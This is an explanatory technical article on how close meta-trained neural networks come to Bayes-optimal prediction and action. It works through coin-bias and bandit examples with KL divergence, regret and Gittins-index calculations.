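# Measuring how close trained agents come to Bayes-optimal behaviour

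## What is a Bayes-optimal agent, and why would training produce one?

A Bayes-optimal agent is a predictor or decision-maker that gets the best possible average result over a known range of tasks without knowing which one it faces. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with stated assumptions about how likely each task is and updates them by the rules of probability as observations come in. It matters for machine learning because neural networks with memory, once trained on many related tasks, often adapt to a new one within a single run of observations, even with their weights fixed. In the DeepMind report *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues argued that this kind of training pushes a network towards the Bayes-optimal agent for its training tasks. For simple tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what that agent would do and so test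 the argument directly.

### A coin with an unknown bias

An experimenter picks a coin's bias θ, its probability of landing heads, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. She tosses the coin twenty times. Before each toss, a predictor states the probability of heads, having seen the earlier tosses but not θ. The experimenter then picks a new θ for the next sequence.

Each coin is a task, and the experimenter picks it from the task distribution. A Bayesian agent uses the same distribution as its prior, its beliefs about the task before any toss. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in one episode, which here means the tosses of the current coin. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the history into the posterior, the probability distribution over possible tasks given the history.

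For a coin of bias θ, a particular sequence of h heads and t tails has probability θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. Since the prior is flat, the posterior density is proportional to that same expression. The agent then averages the forecasts of all possible coins, weighting each coin by its posterior probability. With n = h + t tosses so far, and both integrals running from 0 to 1:

P(heads next | history) = ∫ θ · θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ ÷ ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

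(The last step uses the standard result that the second integral equals h! t!/(n + 1)!.) This average is the posterior predictive forecast, and the formula is Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. Before any toss it gives 1/2. After a single head it gives 2/3, compared with a raw frequency of 1. After 5 heads in 32 tosses it gives 6/34, about 0.18, compared with a raw frequency of about 0.16. The flat prior acts like two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail, which a few dozen real tosses mostly outweigh.

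The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected log loss under the task distribution. Log loss, the usual score for a probabilistic forecast, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Among all sequences from the experimenter's coins that open heads, heads, tails, three-fifths have a head on the next toss, which matches the formula's (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). Average log loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the actual frequency, so a predictor that has seen only those three tosses can do no better than forecast three-fifths. The same reasoning applies to every other history.

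Whether a predictor is Bayes-optimal depends on the task distribution. A predictor that always forecasts 0.9 beats Laplace's rule on a coin of bias 0.9, but does badly on most other coins. A different prior also gives a different optimum. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a prior that favours strongly biased coins, for which the optimal forecast after h heads in n flips is (h + ½)/(n + 1). After one head, this gives 3/4, whereas Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

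Neither formula depends on the order of the tosses. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the history needed for optimal prediction or action. Twenty tosses can produce over a million sequences but only 21 pairs of counts. An optimal predictor therefore only needs to store the two counts, add one to the appropriate count after each toss, and compute the forecast from them.

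### Two levers with unknown payoffs

Unlike prediction, acting affects what an agent observes. The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, which has two levers. Each lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with its own fixed, unknown probability. The experimenter draws both probabilities at the start of an episode, again uniformly, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in a limited number of pulls.

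The posterior works as before, with one pair of counts per lever. A lever with w wins and l losses pays on the next pull with probability (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). Always pulling the lever with the higher probability is not optimal.

Suppose lever A has won 54 of 98 pulls, so its estimated chance of winning is 0.55. Lever B is untried, with an estimated chance of 0.5, and two pulls remain. Pulling A twice gives 1.10 wins on average. Pulling B first gives 0.5 wins on average from the first pull. If B wins, its estimated chance rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If B loses, the agent switches to A, which has a 0.55 chance. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108 wins. B is therefore the better first pull, even though its estimated chance is lower, because the result can improve the agent's next choice. With only one pull left, there is no next choice to improve,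 so A is the better pull.

The general method repeats this calculation backwards from the end of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, sets it out for levers with uniform priors (*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is also the source of the cost estimate below). Write V(b) for the best expected future reward from a set of counts b, and p for the chance that a given lever pays. Then the value of pulling that lever is

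p × (1 + V(b after a win)) + (1 − p) × V(b after a loss)

and V(b) is the larger of the two levers' values. After the last pull V is zero, and everything else follows from there. The rule that picks the lever with the larger value at every set of counts is the Bayes-optimal policy: it earns the highest expected total reward when tasks come from the task distribution and the agent is not told which one it has. It needs no separate instruction to explore. As *VariBAD* (2019) puts the point, such a policy explores only so far as exploring raises the expected return within the time available.

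The computation needed to find the optimal policy exactly grows quickly with the number of levers. With twenty pulls, there are 10,626 possible sets of counts for two levers and about 138 billion for ten. There is a shortcut if the episode has no fixed end and later rewards count for steadily less. Each lever then has its own score, called the Gittins index, and the optimal policy pulls the lever with the highest score. The index is the guaranteed reward per pull that would be as attractive as the uncertain lever. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) gives an example in which each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before. A lever with 16 wins and 18 losses on top of a uniform prior has an expected reward of 0.472 but an index of 0.5044. Pulling it is therefore slightly better than pulling a lever that always gives 0.5, though an agent that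 chose wrongly would lose very little.

### Training on freshly drawn tasks

Nothing so far involves a neural network. The connection runs through meta-training: training one network with memory on many freshly drawn tasks, so that it learns to adapt within an episode while its weights stay fixed. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the procedure as a loop of four steps:

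1. Reset the network's memory.
2. Draw a task from the task distribution.
3. Generate one or more sequences from that task.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the log loss on those sequences.

In the coin task, the network takes a string of heads and tails and outputs a probability for the next toss. It is never given the coin's bias, and the training code doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Why, then, would training produce a Bayesian predictor?

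The answer of Ortega and colleagues is that the Bayesian part is in the sampling. The quantity that a Bayesian agent minimises is an average over two things at once: over tasks, weighted by the prior, and over the sequences that each task could generate. For a network with weights w it is

L(w) = ∫ p(θ) × (expected log loss of the network on sequences from task θ) dθ

This integral is rarely practical to compute for an interesting set of tasks, but it is easy to estimate by drawing a task from p(θ), drawing a sequence from that task, scoring the network on it, and averaging over many such draws. The training loop does this, so the meta-training objective is a sampled (Monte Carlo) approximation of the Bayesian one, and each weight update is a noisy step downhill on L(w). Only the predictor that gives the posterior predictive forecast after every history that can occur reaches the lowest possible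 value of L. Whoever writes the program that generates tasks has therefore chosen a prior, whether or not they think of it that way.

In the coin example, many sequences in a long training run begin heads, heads, tails, and the next flip is heads three-fifths of the time. This is because those sequences come from coins of every bias, in the proportions given by the posterior. A network that fits the frequency of heads after every history has reproduced Laplace's rule without any formula for it.

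Ortega and colleagues also expected training to produce something equivalent to the counting machine inside the network, because its memory must carry a sufficient statistic for its forecasts to be optimal. They trained a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory after each input, on the coin task, and its memory states corresponded to the counts. This was a single illustration on a very easy task. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) later tested the claim systematically in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

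The argument also applies to action, with total reward in place of log loss. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the bandit version, in which a recurrent network trains on problems drawn from a prior and, if training reaches its optimum, mimics the Bayes-optimal policy with its weights fixed. Action adds a difficulty because the data now depend on the network's own choices, so a policy that rarely tries the second lever produces little evidence of how much reward it would have given.

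### Two conditions, and how they fail

The argument so far identifies the solution that minimises the training loss, but a particular network may not reach it. Genewein and colleagues (2023) state two conditions for reaching it. The network must be able to represent the optimal solution with some setting of its weights (they call this realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence).

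An agent may be unable to represent the Bayes-optimal solution because it has too little memory. The same paper proves that a predictor with no memory cannot in general match the Bayesian one, however large it is. If some coins have bias 0.2 and others 0.8, a memoryless predictor has to give the same forecast at toss 50 regardless of the first 49. A memory that is too small causes a milder form of this problem. Mikulik and colleagues point out that a network must be able to hold at least as many distinct states as the optimal solution uses, but they could not precisely measure a network's effective capacity and chose their network sizes by trial runs.

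It is harder to generalise about convergence. Training makes many small adjustments based on finite samples, and it can stall or stop too early. Ortega and colleagues themselves regarded the assumption that training reaches the minimum as very strong.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, bound the gap between a trained network's predictions and Bayes-optimal ones. Their result covers a simplified transformer (the architecture behind current language models) doing regression with squared error. One part of the bound comes from what the network cannot represent, and the other from the limited number of training sequences. Adding learned features shrinks the first part but, for a fixed amount of data, enlarges the second. The theorem assumes that training has found the best weights for its sample, so the convergence condition remains an assumption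 here too.

### Three agents to keep apart

Comparisons in this field involve three agents, and much confusion comes from treating two of them as the same. The first is told the task, such as the coin's bias or the payoff of each lever. The second, the Bayes-optimal agent, has only the task distribution and the history. The third is the trained network.

Suppose an agent has two pulls to spend on two levers it has never tried. An agent that is told the payoffs pulls the better lever twice and earns 4/3 on average, about 1.33. The Bayes-optimal agent, which is not told the payoffs, pulls either lever, stays after a win and switches after a loss, and earns 13/12 on average, about 1.08. If a trained network averages 1.05, it falls 0.28 short of the informed agent. Of that shortfall, 0.25 comes from not knowing the payoffs, which no agent in its position could avoid, and only 0.03 comes from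 the network playing worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. Papers call both the 0.28 and the 0.03 regret, the usual term for a shortfall in reward.

Wakayama and Suzuki similarly split a trained model's expected squared prediction error into a "Bayes Gap", which measures how far the model is from the Bayes-optimal predictor, and a posterior variance, which comes from uncertainty about the task and does not depend on the model. These results hold on average, so a trained network can still easily beat the Bayes-optimal agent by luck on a single sequence.

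The network's own part of the shortfall is never quite zero. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) note in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a transformer trained in this way equals the Bayesian predictor only with sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation, and that these conditions fail in practice. For large language models, nobody can even calculate the exact optimum, because nobody can write down the task distribution behind their training text. This leaves the questions of how to measure a network's distance from the optimum and what a small distance lets us conclude about the network.

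## How is a predictor's distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor measured?

If a predictor gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its log loss is −ln q, which is 0.105 for q = 0.9 and 2.303 for q = 0.1. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Papers in this field also use bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Random outcomes cost even a perfect forecaster something. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads two times in three, and says so, still pays 0.637 nats per toss on average. The informative number is therefore the excess over this unavoidable loss. If outcomes follow a distribution p and the predictor states q, the expected excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) introduces in just this way:

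KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The divergence is never negative. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, the negative of the divergence, which is the sum of p ln(q/p), is at most the sum of q − p, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if q equals p.

### From excess loss to divergence

B(x | h) is the probability that the Bayes-optimal predictor gives to the next outcome x after history h, and Q(x | h) is the probability that the trained network gives. Test tasks come from the task distribution.

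1. Take all the test sequences that begin with h. Among them, x comes next with frequency B(x | h). (This is the three-fifths from the coin sequences that open heads, heads, tails.)
2. At this history, then, the network's expected log loss is −Σ B(x | h) ln Q(x | h), and the Bayes-optimal predictor's is −Σ B(x | h) ln B(x | h).
3. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves Σ B(x | h) ln [B(x | h)/Q(x | h)], which is KL(B ‖ Q) at h.
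4. Averaging over histories, each weighted by how often it comes up, gives

expected loss of Q − expected loss of B = average over h of KL(B(· | h) ‖ Q(· | h))

The left side of the identity is the gap between the predictor and the Bayes-optimal predictor. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for any predictor, and *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) states it in this form for transformers. A researcher can therefore measure the distance by comparing either two scores or two sets of forecasts, and the results must agree on average. The identity depends on step 1, which fails when the test tasks come from a different distribution.

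### Two priors for one coin

Suppose the experimenter draws coin biases uniformly, so Laplace's rule is optimal. The predictor under test instead uses the rule (h + ½)/(n + 1), which corresponds to a Beta(½, ½) prior.

After one head, the optimal forecast is 0.667 and the predictor's is 0.750. The divergence is

⅔ ln(0.667/0.750) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.250) = −0.0785 + 0.0959 = 0.0174 nats

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the optimal forecast is again 0.667, but the predictor's is now 0.682, so the divergence is only 0.0005 nats. The predictor's prior is as wrong as before, but the evidence from ten tosses has mostly outweighed it.

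A predictor that uses the raw frequency as its probability does far worse. After one head, it gives heads probability 1 and tails probability 0. Tails comes next a third of the time, and the log loss is then infinite, so the divergence is infinite too. The problem persists in longer histories. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) find that, on sequences drawn from four symbols, the raw-frequency rule gives some symbol probability zero in 75% of histories of length 16.

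Evaluators can keep the divergence finite by mixing 1% of a uniform forecast into the predictor's forecast. This adds at most −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, to a reasonable predictor's divergence. It reduces the raw-frequency coin predictor's divergence after one head from infinity to 1.13 nats. Mixing in only 0.1% would give 1.90 nats, so the result mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of percentage. A finite divergence is therefore somewhat suspect when the predictor rules out possible outcomes.

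### Adding up over a sequence

The probability a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities at each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so losses and expected excess losses add over time. The KL divergence between two predictors' distributions over whole sequences equals the sum of their expected divergences at each step.

Three tosses are enough to check this by hand. Before the first toss, both coin predictors assign heads a probability of ½, so the divergence is zero. Before the second, it is 0.0174 nats, whichever way the first toss fell. Before the third, the divergence is 0.0223 nats if the first two tosses matched, which has probability ⅔, and zero if they differed, because both predictors then assign ½ again. The average divergence before the third toss is therefore 0.0149 nats, and the sum over three tosses is 0.0323 nats.

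The divergence can also be calculated by treating each of the eight possible sequences as a single outcome. Laplace's rule gives probability ¼ to each of the all-heads and all-tails sequences, and 1/12 to each of the other six. The Beta(½, ½) predictor gives 5/16 to each of the first two and 1/16 to each of the other six. The divergence between these two distributions is ½ ln(4/5) + ½ ln(4/3), which is again 0.0323.

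This total stays below the KL divergence between the two priors, 0.145 nats, however long the sequence.

Reported divergences can differ widely just because some papers sum over steps and others average. Mikulik and colleagues sum the divergence over the 20 steps of an episode, while Chlon and colleagues report it for a single step, in bits. A total of 0.02 nats over 20 steps is an average of 0.001 nats per step.

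The gap can also be split by cause. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* considers a predictor that first condenses the history into a summary and then forecasts from the summary. In its example, two histories are equally common and have the same summary, but the optimal probability for a given token is 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The best forecast from that summary is 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.368 nats after either history. The predictor instead forecasts 0.6, which raises the average gap to 0.388 nats. Of this, 0.368 arises because the summary isn't a sufficient statistic, and better forecasting from the same summary could remove only the other 0.020.

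### Two quantities called regret

The two shortfalls in the lever example have counterparts in prediction, where many papers compare with an oracle that knows the task. Take the second toss of a coin with a uniformly drawn bias:

| Predictor | Expected log loss (nats) | Oracle regret | Gap to Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, told the bias | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| Laplace's rule (Bayes-optimal) | 0.637 | 0.137 | 0 |
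| Beta(½, ½) predictor | 0.654 | 0.154 | 0.017 |

A predictor's oracle regret is its expected excess loss over the oracle. The gap to Bayes is the predictor's oracle regret minus the Bayes-optimal predictor's. The oracle's loss cancels in the subtraction, so computing the gap doesn't require knowing it.

Here too, papers use "regret" for two different quantities. Genewein and colleagues use it for the shortfall against an oracle that knows the true bias at every moment, and Feder and Urbanke also measure regret against an oracle. Chlon and colleagues use it for the divergence from the Bayesian forecast. In the table, the same predictor on the same toss has a regret of 0.154 by the first definition and 0.017 by the second. Hülskamp and colleagues avoid the word and split the excess over the oracle into "context error", which even exact Bayesian prediction incurs because the history is finite,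 and "amortization error", which is the gap to Bayes.

Both quantities rank predictors on the same test in the same order, because they differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the predictor. The Bayes-optimal predictor minimises both, a result that Aitchison published for oracle regret in 1975, as *TabMGP* (2025) recounts. The choice between them matters a great deal when judging how well a network has learned, because oracle regret depends on how hard the tasks are to identify. If there are only two possible coins, equally likely, the Bayesian mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it, so its total oracle regret can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This is a special case of a bound that Ortega and colleagues give for any countable set of tasks. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the mixture's total keeps growing, roughly as half the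 logarithm of the number of tosses, so a network's cumulative oracle regret can keep rising even if the network is Bayes-optimal.

### Why the gap can be negative

The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected loss on average over the task distribution, but another predictor can do better on individual tasks. For a coin with bias 0.9, the Beta(½, ½) predictor's expected loss on the second toss is 0.045 nats lower than that of Laplace's rule, the Bayes-optimal predictor here, because its prior favours strongly biased coins. For a fair coin, its expected loss is 0.085 nats higher. Averaged over all biases, it is higher by the 0.017 nats found earlier.

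Chlon and colleagues give the general formula. If P is the distribution that test sequences actually follow, then

gap = KL(P ‖ Q) − KL(P ‖ B)

where all three are distributions over whole sequences. When test tasks come from the prior, P and B are the same, the second term vanishes, and the gap is a divergence. Otherwise it is a difference between two divergences and can have either sign. For this to happen the test tasks needn't be exotic. Fixing the bias at one value that the prior allows is enough.

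A gap of zero in expected loss on a particular task doesn't show that two predictors agree, because differences between their forecasts can cancel in the average. On a coin with a bias of about 0.82, the two predictors have the same expected loss on the second toss, although after a head one gives another head a probability of 0.667 and the other 0.750. The divergence between the two forecasts at each history cannot cancel in this way, so a test of whether a network agrees with the Bayesian forecast on unusual tasks should compute that divergence and report the difference in loss separately.

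### Other ways to compare two forecasts

KL divergence isn't symmetric. KL(B ‖ Q) weights outcomes by the Bayesian forecast and equals the excess loss, and KL(Q ‖ B) weights them by the network's own forecast and doesn't. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, average the two directions. Three other measures are common:

- Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the midpoint of the two forecasts and averages the KL divergence of each from it. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2. Mikulik and colleagues use it to compare training runs with one another, where neither run is the reference.
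- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. For a coin, it is just the difference between the two forecasts of heads.
- Entropy error is the absolute difference between the entropies of the two forecasts, that is, between how uncertain they are.

The table shows all of these measures for three predictors after one head, when the optimal forecast is 0.667. The third predictor swaps heads and tails. All values except total variation are in nats.

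| Forecast of heads | KL(B ‖ Q) | KL(Q ‖ B) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750, Beta(½, ½) prior | 0.0174 | 0.0164 | 0.0042 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| 1, raw frequency | infinite | 0.405 | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.637 |
| 0.333, heads and tails swapped | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.057 | 0.333 | 0 |

The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters when forecasts are already close to the Bayes-optimal ones, but it matters for the raw-frequency predictor because only one direction shows that the predictor has ruled out a possible outcome. Total variation gives the second and third predictors the same distance, even though one of them will eventually incur an infinite loss.

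Entropy error has the clearest flaw, because it gives a perfect score to a predictor that reverses the Bayes-optimal probabilities. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) use it as their main measure in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They acknowledge that different distributions can have the same entropy, but argue that the structure of their tasks makes this unlikely, and they add KL divergence and total variation as a check. For a predictor trained on log loss, KL(B ‖ Q) is the natural first choice because training reduces it.

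Total variation is easier to interpret, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two. With KL in nats,

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

For the Beta(½, ½) predictor after one head, the bound on the difference between the forecasts is 0.093, and the actual difference is 0.083. A divergence of 0.0001 nats guarantees that the two forecasts differ by less than 0.0071 on every event. *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) states that the same bound applies to the difference in the expected value of any quantity confined to a range of width 1. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence, the divergence has to fall by a factor of four to halve the bound.

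Pinsker's bound on total variation, √(KL/2), reaches 1 at 2 nats and is uninformative from there on, since total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), stays below 1 for any finite KL, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that it is tighter than Pinsker's when KL exceeds about 1.594 nats. Near-optimal predictors have KL divergences far below that value.

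Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of the KL divergence and still holds after averaging over histories, so it can be used to check published numbers. For a task with hidden states, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation of 0.018. With that KL divergence, the average total variation can be at most 0.0074. If both averages cover the same predictions, at least one of the two reported figures is wrong or mislabelled.

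A small total variation does not in general limit the KL divergence, as *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) notes. If a network matches the Bayesian forecast except that it gives probability 0 to an outcome the Bayesian forecast gives 0.001, the total variation is about 0.001 but the divergence is infinite. Bounding the divergence in terms of total variation requires a minimum probability. *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) uses such a bound for two-outcome forecasts. If the predictor never gives either outcome a probability less than α, the divergence is at most 2/α times the squared difference between the forecasts.

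### Estimating the gap from test sequences

The simplest way to estimate the divergence is to run both predictors on sampled sequences and average the logarithm of B(x | h)/Q(x | h) over the outcomes x that occurred. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence cannot (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

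In the coin example, the log ratio is noisy. After one head, it is −0.118 if heads follows and +0.288 if tails does. Its mean, which is the gap, is 0.0174, and its standard deviation is 0.191, eleven times as large. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the gap takes about 12,000 sequences. More sequences are needed as the network gets closer to optimal. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, where the gap is 0.0005, it takes about 380,000.

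Amini and colleagues recommend using sampled sequences only to supply histories, and computing the KL divergence exactly at each history by summing over all possible next outcomes. This takes almost no extra compute because the network already outputs a probability for every outcome, and they prove that the variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. In the coin task, the exact calculation has no sampling noise at a fixed history, so the only remaining variation is between histories. Feder and Urbanke tried both methods on a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, using 4,096 test sequences. The sampled outcomes gave a total gap over 256 predictions of −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014 bits. The exact divergences gave a gap of 0.000012 bits per prediction, with a standard error of about 3% of that value.

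When only the losses are available, the evaluator should test both predictors on the same sequences and subtract one loss from the other within each sequence before averaging, because most of the variation in log loss comes from chance in the tosses, which affects both predictors similarly. In the coin example, separate test sets would need about ten times as many sequences for the same precision after one head, and over two hundred times as many after 7 heads in 10 tosses.

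The standard error is the standard deviation of these per-sequence differences divided by the square root of the number of sequences. Tosses within a sequence share a coin and a history, so counting each toss as a separate data point would be a mistake. This standard error does not include variation between networks trained from different random starts, which takes several training runs to measure.

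The measurement needs one more correction for language models, because they spread probability over a whole vocabulary while the Bayesian forecast covers only the task's symbols. Chlon and colleagues show that the divergence splits exactly into two parts. The first is the divergence after rescaling the model's probabilities for the task's symbols to sum to 1. The second is −ln M, where M is the total probability the model assigned to those symbols before rescaling. With M = 0.9, the second part is 0.105 nats, six times the gap between the two coin priors after one head. An evaluator who rescales without reporting M omits this second part.

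These measures require computing B, but for richer task distributions the best available reference is an approximation. Hülskamp and colleagues study prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on synthetic data tables to predict missing labels. For each task, their reference used 24 chains of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for drawing approximate samples from the posterior. They observe that in earlier work of this kind, the reference scored worse than the network. No network can beat the true optimum on average on tasks from the prior, so a clearly negative gap on those tasks is evidence of a faulty reference.

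Part of the gap can be measured without a reference predictor. Hülskamp and colleagues show that when several networks are trained in the same way, their mean gap to Bayes equals the gap of their averaged forecast plus the amount by which averaging reduces log loss. This reduction can be measured from test data alone, and because the averaged forecast's gap can't be negative, the reduction is a lower limit on the mean gap. Chlon and colleagues apply the same algebra to a single network that reads the same observations in different orders. For example, if the correct probability of heads is ½ and the network forecasts 0.45 after head–tail and 0.55 after tail–head, each forecast has a gap of 0.005 nats, and averaging the two removes the error completely. Averaging doesn't reduce errors shared by every network or every ordering, so the gap can be large even when the lower limit is zero.

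## How is an agent's regret against the Bayes-optimal policy measured?

For an agent that acts, the comparison with the optimum uses reward instead of log loss. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, write U(π, β) for the expected total reward of a policy π when tasks come from the distribution β. U*(β) is the highest value that any policy can reach without being told the task. Then

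Bayes-optimal regret of π = U*(β) − U(π, β)

Regret is zero for the Bayes-optimal policy and never negative. U* depends on the task distribution, the length of the episode and any discounting of later rewards, so a regret figure means little unless the evaluator states all three.

### A safe lever and an unknown one

In each episode, an agent makes two pulls, choosing either a safe lever or an unknown lever each time. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.55. The unknown lever gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of the episode.

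This is the same calculation as for levers A and B in the first section, except that the agent now knows the safe lever's payoff exactly. An agent that tries the unknown lever first, then stays after a win and switches after a loss, earns 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.1083 on average. Pulling the safe lever twice earns 1.10, so the Bayes-optimal policy tries the unknown lever first.

An agent that is told p pulls the better lever twice. This is the safe lever in 55% of episodes, and in the other 45%, p averages 0.775. The agent's expected total is therefore 2 × (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.775) = 1.3025.

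| Policy | Expected reward | Oracle regret | Bayes-optimal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told p | 1.3025 | 0 | – |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.1083 | 0.1942 | 0 |
| Always the safe lever | 1.1000 | 0.2025 | 0.0083 |
| A random lever each time | 1.0500 | 0.2525 | 0.0583 |
| Always the unknown lever | 1.0000 | 0.3025 | 0.1083 |

Always pulling the safe lever requires no memory or learning and comes within 0.8% of the optimum, so an agent could have very small regret on this task without ever using an observation.

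### Splitting the shortfall

The table illustrates an identity that Kleine Buening and colleagues state for any policy and any prior:

agent's oracle regret = Bayes-optimal policy's oracle regret + agent's Bayes-optimal regret

The identity follows from adding and subtracting U*(β). For the safe policy, it gives 0.2025 = 0.1942 + 0.0083. The 0.1942, which is 96% of the safe policy's oracle regret, is unavoidable for an agent that doesn't know p.

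"Bayesian regret" is easy to confuse with regret against the Bayes-optimal policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the term for oracle regret averaged over the prior, as do Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*. This quantity is usually positive even for a Bayes-optimal policy.

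As with log loss, the Bayes-optimal policy is best only on average. For a given p, it earns (p − 0.55)(1 + p) more than the safe policy. This difference is negative whenever p is below 0.55, which happens in 55% of episodes. At p = 0.1 the Bayes-optimal policy earns 0.605 against 1.10, and at p = 0.9 it earns 1.765 against 1.10. The safe policy's regret of 0.0083 is the average of these differences, and it is small because they mostly cancel.

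Regret can also be split by decision. V(h) is the best expected future reward after history h, and V(h, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a next and acts optimally from then on. The regret from action a is V(h) − V(h, a).

1. V(h, a) is the expected value of the next reward plus V at the history that results.
2. The cost of a is therefore the expected value of V(h), minus the next reward, minus V at the next history.
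3. Adding these costs over an episode cancels every V except the one at the start, which is U*(β), and the one at the end, which is zero. This leaves U*(β) minus the agent's expected total reward.

An agent's Bayes-optimal regret is thus the expected sum of the value lost by each of its actions, over the histories it reaches. For the safe policy, the first pull loses 0.0083. The second loses nothing, because the safe lever is the better choice with one pull left.

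### Why action probabilities are a poor comparison

Mikulik and colleagues compare rewards rather than action probabilities in their lever tasks because the Bayes-optimal action, unlike the Bayes-optimal forecast, may not be unique. If two untried levers have the same prior, one optimal agent may always start with the left lever and another with the right. Their action probabilities are as far apart as possible, with a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, yet both agents have zero regret. More generally, O'Donoghue notes that a policy is optimal if it chooses only actions with the highest value, however it divides its choices among them.

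Action probabilities are misleading even when only one action is best. An agent that picks the wrong action 1% of the time has the same divergence from the optimal policy whether the mistake reduces the reward by a tenth or by a millionth.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* gives an example of a mistake that loses very little reward. As in the first section, the agent chooses between a lever that always gives 0.5 and an uncertain one with a Gittins index of 0.5044. With 5% discounting per step, a steady reward of 0.5044 is worth 0.5044/(1 − 0.95) = 10.088 in total, which the paper gives as the value of pulling the uncertain lever, the correct action. Pulling the sure lever once and then returning to the uncertain one is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 10.088 = 10.0836. The mistake loses 0.0044, or less than 0.05% of the total.

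The sure lever reveals nothing, so an agent with a fixed rule that chooses it once will choose it forever. That agent still collects 10 and loses at most 0.088. This loss is an upper limit because the index values the uncertain lever alongside an alternative that pays 0.5044, while the actual alternative pays only 0.5. The paper tests its own planning algorithm by the share of runs in which it picks the correct action, so choosing the sure lever counts as a complete failure even though the loss is small. It finds that the algorithm converges slowly in near-ties like this one.

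Conversely, regret can miss errors in an agent's forecasts. Suppose an agent in the two-pull task wrongly uses a Beta(½, ½) prior for the unknown lever. It estimates the lever's chance of winning at 0.75 instead of 0.667 after a win, and at 0.25 instead of 0.333 after a loss. It still tries the unknown lever first, stays after a win and switches after a loss, so its regret is zero. An agent with a Beta(2, 2) prior, which favours middling values of p, expects a total reward of only 1.075 if it tries the unknown lever first, so it pulls the safe lever twice and has a regret of 0.0083. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest using Bayes-optimal regret to measure how much reward an agent loses by having the wrong prior, but zero regret does not show that the prior is right.

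A small KL divergence does limit the expected loss from a single decision. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action that looks best under its forecast Q when the correct forecast is B. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected payoff of any action differs by at most √(KL/2) between the two forecasts. At worst, the agent overrates its chosen action and underrates the best action by this amount each, so its expected loss is at most 2√(KL/2) = √(2 KL). A divergence of 0.0001 nats limits the loss to 0.014, and the 0.0174 nats between the two coin priors after one head limits it to 0.187. This bound doesn't apply directly to a whole episode, where each action also affects what the agent learns.

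### The Gittins index as a reference

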